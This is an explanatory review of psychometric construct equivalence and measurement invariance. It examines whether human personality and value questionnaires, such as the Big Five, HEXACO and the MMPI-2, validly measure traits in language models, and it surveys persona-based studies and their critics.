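# Construct Equivalence: Whether Personality and Value Constructs Mean the Same Thing for Language Models as for Humans

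## How psychologists test whether a construct is the same in two groups

Construct equivalence means that a psychological attribute, and a score on it, have the same meaning in two populations. Psychologists developed the idea to compare groups of people, such as citizens of different countries or speakers of different languages. It now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers give these models personality and value questionnaires written for people and often interpret the scores as they would a person's. When does a score of 4 out of 5 on agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and cooperative, mean the same thing for a language model as for a person?

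Researchers have taken four broad positions on whether personality and value constructs mean the same thing for language models as for humans. Some think human tests can be validated on models, while others think the tests don't apply to models at all. A third group thinks models share the human concepts of traits without necessarily having the traits, and a fourth thinks models need constructs of their own. Nearly all of them use terms that psychologists had already developed for comparing people.

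### One questionnaire, two kinds of respondent

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, or items, usually answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). An agreeableness test might include "I sympathise with other people's feelings", which is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more of the trait. It might also include "I am not interested in other people's problems", which is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less of it. Before averaging the answers, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. A person who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore scores 4.

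With a model, the researcher puts the item and the answer options into a text prompt and tells the model to reply with only one option. The researcher can then record the number in the model's written reply, or look at the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and take either the most likely option or a probability-weighted average. The researcher then calculates scores the same way as for a person. Some studies send each item in a new conversation, and others send the whole questionnaire at once. Sometimes they also use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. These differences make it unclear what should count as one respondent.

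Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items helps distinguish considerate people from respondents who pick the same number whatever the item says. A respondent who picks 4 for every item gets a 4 on the forward-keyed item above and a 2 on the reverse-keyed one, for an average of 3. On a test with only forward-keyed items, the same respondent would score 4, the same as a considerate person.

### Constructs and latent variables

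A construct is an attribute, such as agreeableness, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from several indicators. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which established the modern use of the word, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". This definition mentions only people. Researchers expect people who have the attribute to act in a certain way, with some probability, in a certain situation.

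A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model introduces to explain why answers to different items correlate. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, warn against confusing latent variables with constructs. An analyst creates a latent variable and can compute each respondent's predicted score on it, whereas a construct gets its meaning from a theory and from its relations to other constructs, and nobody can compute a score on it directly. Going from answers to a construct therefore takes two inferences, from the answers to a latent variable and then from the latent variable to the construct.

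The second inference can fail even when the first succeeds. When researchers apply the usual statistical model of human abilities to language models' scores on many benchmark tests, they find one dominant latent variable. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) finds that this variable appears to stand in for the size of the model, a design parameter listed in its specifications, rather than for general ability, which is how psychologists interpret a similar result in people. Human populations have no counterpart to that parameter, so the human procedure does not account for it.

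Four human frameworks supply most of the constructs that researchers have tried on models.

The Big Five describes personality using five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and low mood). Psychologists arrived at it largely by studying which adjectives tend to go together when people describe one another. It describes how people differ but does little to explain what causes those differences.

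HEXACO, which Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton developed from similar word studies in several languages, has six traits. It adds honesty-humility, the tendency to be sincere and fair and not to claim special treatment. It also defines some of the other traits differently. For example, irritability counts towards low agreeableness in HEXACO but towards neuroticism in the Big Five.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values describes what people find important. Its best-known version arranges ten values, including power, security, benevolence and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, serve compatible aims, and a person who ranks one highly tends to rank the other highly too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). The circle therefore predicts the whole pattern of correlations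 among the values.

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns. The standard questionnaire covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and a later revision divides fairness into equality and proportionality. From the start, much of the research using the questionnaire has compared political groups.

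### The factor model and the definition of invariance

The usual statistical link between a trait and an answer is the factor model, in which "factor" is another word for latent variable. For one item and one trait it reads:

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is a respondent's answer to the item. The loading is how much the answer changes with the trait, so with a loading of 0.8, a respondent one unit higher on the trait answers 0.8 of a point higher on average. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The error is the part of the answer that the trait and intercept don't explain, such as the effect of a misreading or something peculiar to that item. A reverse-keyed item has a negative loading if the researcher doesn't reverse-score its answers. In a test with several traits, each trait adds a loading × trait term, although most test designers want each item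 to depend on only one trait.

Measurement invariance is the property that respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of the three quantities, where x is the answer, w the latent trait, v the group and F the probability distribution. Take all the respondents whose agreeableness is exactly 3. If invariance holds, someone who already knows that fact learns nothing more about their likely answers from hearing which group each belongs to. The groups may still differ in how agreeable they are on average. Invariance concerns how the trait turns into answers and leaves the amount of the trait open.

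Meredith's definition assumes that the groups are parts of a parent population for which the test is appropriate. Women and men belong to one population in an obvious sense that people and language models do not, so anyone who applies the definition to people and models needs to justify that assumption. Invariance also depends on how the population is divided. Meredith points out that a test that works the same way for both sexes may stop doing so once the researcher divides each sex by age.

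### What each step permits

In practice, researchers test the definition in steps, comparing parts of the factor model between groups from the least strict test to the most strict.

| Step | What has to be equal in both groups | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which items belong to each | The broad shape of the test, but no scores |
| Metric (or weak) | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
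| Scalar (or strong) | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Individual scores, with equal precision in both groups |

Failure at the first step is the most serious. Either the test measures different constructs in the two groups, or it measures the same constructs through different sets of items. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which evaluates a depression questionnaire, concludes that scale scores are not comparable in either case. Failure at the metric step means that the items carry different weights in the two groups. For example, "I sympathise with other people's feelings" might be central to agreeableness in one group and nearly irrelevant to it in the other. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* treats metric failure as a sign that the groups do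 not understand the construct in the same way.

Saying that a person and a model are equally agreeable because both scored 4 compares their levels of the trait, which requires at least scalar invariance.

Researchers disagree about whether comparing group averages also requires the strict step. Meredith argues that it does because, if answers are noisier in one group, two applicants with the same qualifications but from different groups will have different chances of passing a cut-off. Wu and colleagues agree with Meredith. They cite a review of invariance studies in applied psychology, published in 2000, which found that 99% had tested the loadings, 49% the error variances, and only 12% the intercepts. Many published comparisons of group averages therefore skipped the intercept test, which such comparisons require.

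### How an intercept can imitate a trait

A numerical example shows the problem with unequal intercepts. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, and the average trait level is 2.5 in both. The item's intercept is 1.0 in group A and 1.6 in group B, and the errors average zero in each group.

Group A: 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0

Group B: 1.6 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.6

The observed averages differ by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, even though both groups have the same trait level. A researcher who assumed an intercept of 1.0 in both groups would calculate group B's trait level as (3.6 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 3.25, and would wrongly report that group B has 0.75 units more of the trait. An intercept can be higher in one group for many reasons. For example, the wording may be more flattering in one language, or one group may be more inclined to agree.

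Unequal loadings cause a different problem, because the gap between the groups' answers then depends on the trait level. If the intercept is 1.0 in both groups but the loading is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, the groups' expected answers differ by 0.4 of a point at a trait level of 1 and by 1.6 points at a level of 4. Adding a fixed amount to one group's answers therefore can't put both groups on the same scale.

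The example also shows a limit of the method. Suppose every item on the test has a loading of 0.8 and every intercept is 0.6 higher in group B. The averages then look exactly as they would if the intercepts were equal and group B's trait level were 3.25. The analyst cannot distinguish these two explanations from the data alone, and needs at least one item known, or reasonably believed, to work the same way in both groups. Reverse-keyed items also help, because more agreeableness would lower the raw answers to "I am not interested in other people's problems", whereas a readiness to agree with anything would raise them.

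### Finding a factor structure and testing it

A test's factor structure is how many latent variables, or factors, it has and which items belong to each. Researchers look for this structure with exploratory factor analysis and test it with confirmatory factor analysis. In exploratory analysis, every item is free to load on every factor, and the analyst decides how many factors to keep, then infers the structure from the results. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst specifies the structure beforehand, usually by fixing each item's loadings at zero on every factor except its own, then checks how closely the correlations between items implied by the model match those in the data.

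A measurement model almost never matches the data exactly, and in large samples even trivial discrepancies are statistically significant. Researchers therefore use fit indices. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) explains these indices and applies them to published work. Two of these indices appear throughout the literature on language models. Both are calculated from χ², which grows with the mismatch between model and data, and the model's degrees of freedom, df, which is the value χ² would take on average if the model were correct.

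The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, spreads the excess mismatch over the degrees of freedom and the sample size N:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / ((N − 1) × df)]

with zero as its floor. The comparative fit index, or CFI, asks how much of the mismatch of a baseline model the proposed model removes. The baseline supposes that no item correlates with any other:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of baseline − df of baseline)

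which holds in the ordinary case where the baseline fits worse. A good model has a low RMSEA and a CFI near 1. Take a test with 16 items and two factors, 501 respondents, a χ² of 183 and 103 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is about .04. If the baseline has a χ² of 2,120 on 120 degrees of freedom, the CFI is 1 − 80/2,000, or .96. Had the items correlated only weakly, the baseline χ² might have been 520, and the CFI would have fallen to .80 with the RMSEA unchanged. The two indices can disagree, then, without anyone having made a mistake.

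The usual rules of thumb are a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06, which researchers usually trace to simulations that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler published in 1999. *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, a study of a wellness questionnaire for women, does not rely on these cut-offs alone, because they generalise poorly to tests with different numbers of items, loading strengths or estimation methods. Published human questionnaires also often miss them. Goretzko and colleagues took the best-fitting model from each of 220 studies in the journal *Psychological Assessment*, and only 55% had a CFI above .95. A CFI of .91 for a language model's answers to some test is therefore not enough to show that they depart from human psychology. It is more sensible to compare that fit with the fit of the same test, under the same factor model, in human data.

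To test invariance, the analyst fits the factor model to both groups together, constraining first the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well. Each step worsens the fit somewhat, so the analyst checks whether it has become much worse. Wu and colleagues recommend a rule from later simulations that a drop in CFI of more than .01 counts against the constraint just added. The older test, based on the change in χ², can be significant for very small differences when the sample is large.

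### Metric without scalar invariance among people

Scalar invariance often fails between groups of people who speak the same language and live in the same country. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, examines a well-known puzzle in American political science. Black respondents score higher than White respondents on the standard measure of authoritarianism, a disposition towards conformity and punitive social control, yet express more egalitarian views on policy. The measure consists of four questions in which respondents choose which of two qualities matters more in a child: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, and being considerate or being well behaved.

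Each item has two options, so the model uses thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the trait level at which a respondent switches from one option to the other. Zheng fitted the model to four national surveys from 2008 and 2016, adding four more items on unrelated subjects to each survey to anchor the scale. Requiring equal loadings did not significantly worsen the fit in any survey, with p-values between .096 and .714. Requiring equal thresholds worsened it in all four. In the 2008 American National Election Study, seven constraints on loadings raised the misfit statistic by 4.6, and five constraints on thresholds raised it by 59.7. In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the "authoritarian" option at a lower level of the trait than White respondents did. One plausible reason is that valuing respect for elders can express a norm between generations that has little to do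 with a preference for hierarchy.

After correcting for the thresholds, Zheng still finds a higher average trait level among Black respondents in three of the surveys, but not in the fourth. This second result is less certain than the first, because when Zheng tested the anchors on their own, their thresholds also differed between the groups in three of the four surveys. Zheng argues that anchors need only have equal loadings. Judging by the arithmetic above, equal loadings are probably not enough, because a shift in intercepts or thresholds can be mistaken for a difference in the trait.

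In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalyzed a survey of trust in scientists with 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions. They found metric invariance but not scalar invariance. They then used a method called alignment, which estimates comparable scores while allowing some items to work differently from place to place. It worked for two of the questionnaire's four factors. On those two, alignment changed the rank of 36 of the 68 places but preserved the broad order, with the old and new rankings correlating at .995.

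Yang and Ma also describe a disagreement over whether invariance is necessary. Christian Welzel and colleagues think the concern is overstated because the tests are biased against constructs on which groups differ most. When a group's answers cluster near one end of the scale, they vary little, which lowers correlations and loadings. They would judge a measure by whether it correlates with other things as theory predicts. Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that those correlations are hard to interpret if the scores are not comparable. Welzel's point about clustering matters for language models, because a group of respondents who nearly all give the most agreeable answer could fail an invariance test for that reason alone. But it doesn't justify comparing the groups' levels of a trait, since answers can also cluster near the end of the scale because a group has a higher intercept, not more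 of the trait.

### Reliability, validity and the nomological net

When invariance holds, it shows that a latent variable behaves the same way in two groups, but not what that variable is. Wu and colleagues concede this limit in their own field, where studies of "construct comparability" establish at best that the latent variables are equivalent.

Reliability, the consistency of a measurement, does not show that a test measures the same construct in two groups either. The most common index of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with the average correlation between them. In the standardised version, ten items with an average correlation of .3 give an alpha of about .81, which most researchers would accept. But alpha does not depend on why the items correlate. If a test has only forward-keyed items, differences in how readily respondents agree with anything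 will raise alpha as effectively as differences in agreeableness. Cronbach and Meehl cite a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. They also note that scores may be perfectly steady under one instruction but change greatly under another, for instance when the tester replaces "tell the truth" with "make yourself look good to an employer". Such a change limits how far researchers can interpret the score as the respondent's typical behaviour.

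A test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Part of the evidence for validity comes from correlations with other measures. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with different measures of the same construct, such as ratings by friends, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of other constructs. A test needs both, because a happiness scale that correlates strongly with contentment may correlate just as strongly with depression.

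Cronbach and Meehl show with an invented case how this evidence builds up. A test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. It may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how far painful shocks disrupt thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. The test turns out to have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Each result adds a strand to what they call the nomological net, the web of relations between a construct, its indicators, other constructs and behaviour that gives the construct its meaning. (A rival view makes validity depend on whether the attribute exists and causes the answers, and it matters a great deal to those who reject human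 tests for models.)

A developed nomological net can connect findings that look unrelated. The psychopathic deviate scale of the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire from the 1940s, was first used to pick out a certain group of hospital patients. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and pupils who later dropped out of school. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed all of these results, although no simple description of behaviour covers them.

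On this account, two very different procedures can measure the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl observe that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although no single instrument can measure both, because physical theory ties both measurements to one quantity. Similarly, a language model could have a trait in the relevant sense even if the right test for it looked nothing like a human questionnaire. Giving a model and a person the same questionnaire also establishes very little about whether they share a trait. To show that they do, researchers would need to find that the model's score relates to its other scores and to its behavior in the same way that a person's does.

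Human tests do not always meet that demanding standard. Cronbach and Meehl thought most psychological nets were vague and full of gaps, and warned that users who disagree about the net will draw opposite conclusions from the same result. For example, evidence that a test picks up repressed hostility will persuade one psychologist that it measures aggressiveness and another that it does not. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Those measures have no well-tested human net to compare a model's scores with.

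## The case that human trait tests can be validated on language models

Some researchers treat language models as one more population in which to check the reliability and validity of human questionnaires. They have some reason to expect success, because the models learned from text that people wrote. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) argues that this text contains "sediments" of its writers' personalities, values and prejudices, and that a model trained on it acquires traits, "metaphorically speaking". Those traits may affect the model's output when, for example, a company uses it to sort job applications. The paper proposes using the questionnaires as diagnostic tools for models, because they consist of language, as do a model's inputs and outputs.

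The argument requires only that a model's answers and other outputs fit the same nomological net as a person's, not that the model feel anxious or friendly.

Pellert and colleagues tried the idea on older models, related to Google's BERT, that estimate whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, they recorded the probability the model gave each answer option. The six English-language models all scored fairly high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. On the moral foundations questionnaire, most models gave more weight to authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. These profiles are easy to interpret, but there was little evidence yet that they were valid. In support, Pellert and colleagues noted that the models did not rate opposite ends of the scale as equally likely answers to the same item, but they described several of their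 assumptions as "so far untested".

### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues carried out the missing tests in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They later extended their preprint to 18 models, the newest from 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2025. In an announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to validate an evaluation of an AI system and test how well it predicts behaviour.

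Researchers calculate reliability and validity from differences between respondents, but one model with one prompt supplies only one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the prompt. Each prompt told the model to answer as the person described in one of 50 short biographies from PersonaChat, a collection of dialogues between people playing invented characters. One biography begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father." The prompt then introduced the test item with one of five phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and explained the answer scale in one of five wordings. Each of the 1,250 possible combinations served as one simulated respondent across all the tests. With 419 items, each in a separate prompt, every model produced 523,750 answers.

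The main inventory was the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items, 60 for each Big Five trait. The 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) also measured these traits. Eleven other scales measured things that psychologists know are related to the Big Five in people: positive and negative mood (extraversion and neuroticism), four forms of aggression (agreeableness), the values of achievement, conformity and security (conscientiousness), and two aspects of seeing oneself as creative (openness).

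Serapio-García and colleagues checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha and two related indices. For convergent validity, they correlated each IPIP-NEO trait with the same trait on the BFI. For discriminant validity, they required these correlations to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least .40 on average. They considered a test to have criterion validity if its correlations with the 11 other scales matched or exceeded those in human studies.

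### Results by size and training

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, failed almost completely. Google's PaLM 62B, a base model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had alphas between −.55 and .67. A negative alpha means items meant to measure the same trait tend to correlate negatively. Flan-PaLM 62B, the same model after further training to follow instructions (instruction tuning), had an average reliability in the mid to high .90s.

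The validity results follow the same pattern. In this selection from the preprint, the last column shows how much same-trait correlations exceed different-trait correlations, on average.

| Model | Training | Same-trait correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |
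| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |

The best evidence in the study is the comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. PaLM 62B and Flan-PaLM 62B received the same biographies and items, but their scores on two inventories correlated at .05 for PaLM and .87 for Flan-PaLM. The prompts alone can't explain that difference. Model size also mattered, though mainly among instruction-tuned models.

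Correlations with the other scales were often strong. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with the values of achievement (.74), conformity (.73) and security (.59). In the larger tuned versions of PaLM and Llama 2, openness correlated with the creativity scales at .59 to .84. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that whatever makes larger tuned models better at understanding language and following instructions also makes them better at emulating traits.

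The number of models that passed depends on the criterion. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the study found high reliability and validity in 8 of the 18 models. The preprint also gives eight models a favourable overall rating, but that rating includes results from later experiments on changing the models' scores. Only five models reach the .40 gap: three versions of Flan-PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o.

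Traits can be poorly separated even when same-trait correlations exceed different-trait correlations by .40. If GPT-4o's same-trait correlations average .90 and the gap is .48, its different traits correlate at about .42 on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure is .56. In people, the Big Five correlate only weakly with one another. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated chatbot users. Different methods of measuring the same narrow trait agreed well, with an average correlation of .73, but only 68% of the tests also met both standard requirements for distinguishing that trait from others.

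The rule for criterion validity is also generous, because it accepts correlations stronger than those found in humans. That is reasonable for showing that a test picks up something related to creativity, for example. But if openness means the same thing in models and people, it should correlate with creativity about as strongly in both, so a much stronger correlation in models is a sign that the meaning differs.

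### From questionnaire answers to generated text

Serapio-García and colleagues had so far checked questionnaires only against other questionnaires. Their scores might agree because of the shared format, a problem psychologists call common method bias. They therefore looked for the same traits in ordinary writing.

They first added trait descriptions to the prompts, using 104 adjectives, including pairs such as "silent" and "talkative", and set each trait to one of nine levels with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. In Flan-PaLM 540B, going from the lowest level to the highest moved the median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Prompts changed scores less when they set all five traits at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness then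 rose only from 2.88 to 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set agreeableness alone. *Vibe Check* (2025) later used prompts to set all 243 combinations of three levels on five traits, and also reported reliable scores with the expected relations to other measures.

Next, the largest model in each of four families wrote social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts (five traits at nine levels, each combined with 50 biographies). Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text, rated the updates. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. The trait levels requested in the prompts also correlated with the ratings, averaging from .68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to .82 for GPT-4o. The weakest correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

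This at least partly answers the worry about shared format, since writing a status update is very different from choosing a number. But the comparison with .38 favors the models unfairly. The researchers used the same adjectives in the prompts for the questionnaire and the updates, which gave both results a common cause, whereas participants in the human study weren't told how extraverted to be. The researchers also spread the trait levels evenly from one extreme to the other, while most people are near the middle, and a wider spread usually raises correlations.

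The result is therefore strong evidence that a capable model can follow a personality description in two quite different tasks. Later authors sometimes take it to show more. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) cites the preprint when stating that models "exhibit stable and interpretable personality profiles". But the reliability and validity figures describe differences between personas, and a model could produce all of them even if it had no stable profile when answering without a persona.

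### Keeping the constructs but changing the questions

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) studies models without personas, and replaces the human questionnaire while keeping its constructs. It treats personality as "an enduring pattern of behavior and linguistic output", not an inner mechanism or a cause of behaviour. On this definition, a model can have a personality regardless of what happens inside it. Researchers who think a test is valid only if the attribute it measures causes the answers would reject the definition, for people as well as for models.

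If personality is a pattern of behaviour, asking a model to describe itself is an indirect way to measure it. Lee and colleagues built a test called TRAIT that presents situations instead. They started with 71 human items, 44 from the BFI and 27 from a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then combined each one with five everyday situations drawn from a large database of common-sense knowledge. Each of the resulting 8,000 questions has two answers typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it.

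For example, the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable" was the basis for a question from someone who walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The possible answers include walking alone and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. In a sample of 200 items, two psychology professionals correctly identified which answers were high or low on the trait 97.5% of the time.

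TRAIT worked better than the human questionnaires in eight models. When the models could reply freely, they refused to answer 54% of the BFI items but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. When a prompt asked for a high or low level of a trait, TRAIT scores moved in the right direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45% for the BFI. Reversing the order of the options changed 62% of BFI answers and 33.5% of TRAIT answers. That is a large improvement, but a test is still not very reliable if reversing the options changes a third of the answers.

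The scores seem to reflect differences in how developers trained the models. Instruction tuning raised the agreeableness of Llama 2 7B by 22.9 points out of 100 and lowered its extraversion by the same amount. Further training on human or AI preferences between answers changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

Lee and colleagues also call the models' personalities consistent, but the evidence is mixed. For each description, they counted how often a model chose the high answer across the five situations. On agreeableness and extraversion, the answers split two against three for just over half of the descriptions. Five coin tosses split that way 62.5% of the time, so the answers were only a little more uniform than coin tosses. Answers on narcissism were much more consistent, with the same kind of answer in all five situations for 61% of descriptions. Lee and colleagues reply that people also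 behave differently in different situations. That is true, but a person's trait score is useful because some of their behavior stays the same across situations. The models' scores are also hard to compare with human ones. GPT-4's agreeableness score of 86 on TRAIT doesn't correspond to any particular score on the BFI, so researchers would need people's answers to TRAIT to make the comparison.

### A clinical questionnaire with built-in checks

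*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) extends the case to the MMPI-2, a revision of the clinical questionnaire that Cronbach and Meehl discussed. The MMPI-2 has 567 true-or-false statements, many with no obvious purpose, such as "I like to read scientific and technical literature". It also has validity scales, which detect respondents who answer carelessly or defensively. Most questionnaires that researchers give to models lack these checks.

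The study used 15 of the test's scales, including anxiety, depression and cynicism. Each model answered as 100 PersonaChat characters, first with only the character's biography and then with added sentences meant to lower the score on one scale, raise it slightly or raise it strongly. For depression, the sentence meant to raise the score slightly was "I tend to have a passive personal attitude". In large instruction-tuned models, scores moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time with sentences meant to raise them strongly and 95% to 97% of the time with sentences meant to lower them. Smaller models were about 2% less accurate and base models about 4% less. Internal consistency (alpha) was around .8 in most models, close to the values for people.

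Validity scales, designed to detect when a person's answers can't be trusted, also flagged language models whose scores meant little. Falcon-7B Instruct, a small open model, answered "true" 96% of the time, and the scale for indiscriminate agreement flagged it. Another scale compares answers to pairs of similar or opposite statements. Models that scored above 80 on it, the usual cut-off for rejecting a person's answers, also had untrustworthy alphas.

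The links to behaviour are harder to interpret. Models that scored higher on defensiveness gave longer answers to questions on two reasoning benchmarks, with rank correlations of .74 and .81. Models that scored higher on depression more often changed their answers on one of the benchmarks when the request went from polite to rude (.78). It isn't clear why defensiveness in the human sense would lead to longer answers. Training a model to explain its reasoning might raise both its defensiveness score and the length of its answers.

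MindShift also does not compare trait levels between models and people. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that models' average scores differed so much from people's that they calculated norms from 41 language models instead of using human norms. A depression score of 60 therefore means one standard deviation above the average for models, and does not show whether the model resembles a depressed person.

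### Personas with little information about personality

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) was the main empirical reply. One of its authors had led the study it followed up. Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI and eight of the related scales, using two sets of personas. One set consisted of 150 biographies from PersonaChat. The other described 1,000 real people from a BBC personality survey by age, sex, ethnicity, country, education, occupation, income, relationship status and number of children. Neither set used the trait adjectives from the earlier experiments.

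With the PersonaChat biographies, GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least .70 on all 13 scales and GPT-3.5 on 11. With the profiles of real people, GPT-4 reached that level on only four scales and GPT-3.5 on three, and several alphas were between .10 and .50. Correlations with mood, aggression and creativity were also mostly weaker than with the biographies. On a five-point scale, the models' trait scores differed from those of the real person by .62 to .63 points on average, and the errors were larger for people with less socially desirable personalities. The Big Five factor structure did not fully appear with either kind of persona.

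A likely explanation is that some PersonaChat personas include details about personality. Characters say that they have depression and anxiety and don't go out much, that they are "usually very shy", or that people notice how organised they are. These details help the model answer items about anxiety, shyness or tidiness. A profile of a married 45-year-old accountant with two children helps very little, because demographic facts are only weakly related to personality. Petrov and colleagues offer much the same explanation. They add that this may be why earlier researchers had more success using demographic profiles to simulate votes, which are more directly connected to demographics in models' training text.

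The way the model answers makes the problem worse. A real accountant who is anxious stays anxious from one question to the next, so her answers tend to be consistent even if the researcher knows only her job and age. Petrov and colleagues sent each item in a separate conversation and set the model to give its most likely response each time, so only the prompt's text could link the answers. If that text says little about anxiety, answers to the anxiety items are unlikely to correlate strongly across personas. If the average correlation between items on a ten-item test falls from .3 to .05, alpha falls from .81 to about .34.

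The same reasoning applies to the more successful results. Serapio-García and colleagues also asked each item separately, so a simulated respondent's consistency had to come from its biography and the surrounding wording. Petrov and colleagues kept that wording fixed because the earlier study had found it made little difference. If that is right, the earlier study's 1,250 simulated respondents were closer to 50 respondents, each answering 25 times. High reliability in this design means that the biographies differ in ways relevant to personality and that the model uses those differences consistently, rather than that the test measures a trait of the model itself.

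This may also explain why different traits correlate too strongly. With PersonaChat biographies, Petrov and colleagues found that the Big Five traits correlated much more strongly than they do in people. A few sentences about someone who drinks a lot and blames others may lower the model's scores on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability together, because they give a generally bad impression without details that would separate the traits.

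A recent experiment suggests that language models answer trait questionnaires more like humans when they are given more information about the person they are simulating. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained small additions to two open models so that each could take a person's five trait scores as numbers instead of a description in words. They used 15,775 people's answers to 30 Big Five items for training. On 20 other items, the simulated respondents' factor pattern had a similarity of about .85 to the human one, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary persona prompts achieved roughly half that. The trait scores also related in the expected direction to questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, none of which were part of the training. Milano and Marocco acknowledge some circularity, since the trait scores and the correlations among them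 came from human data. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can reproduce much of the human pattern when given a human's traits, but it does not show whether the unmodified models have traits of their own that a questionnaire could measure.

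## The case that human trait tests do not apply to language models

Some researchers object in principle to giving models human personality tests. They accept that a model's answers can be consistent, and that its scores on different questionnaires can correlate, but deny that the scores measure personality. Their argument has roughly this structure:

1. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.
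2. Human personality tests measure lasting dispositions inside a person that shape how the person thinks, feels and behaves.
3. Language models do not have those dispositions.
4. Therefore, human personality tests do not measure personality in language models, whatever scores the models get.

The parts of this argument come from different papers, and some researchers defend only a cautious version of it. They argue that nobody has shown that models have the dispositions the tests are meant to measure, so it is unjustified to interpret the scores as if they did. A further objection concerns how psychologists calibrate tests, and it does not depend on what exists inside a model.

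### Measuring something that may not exist

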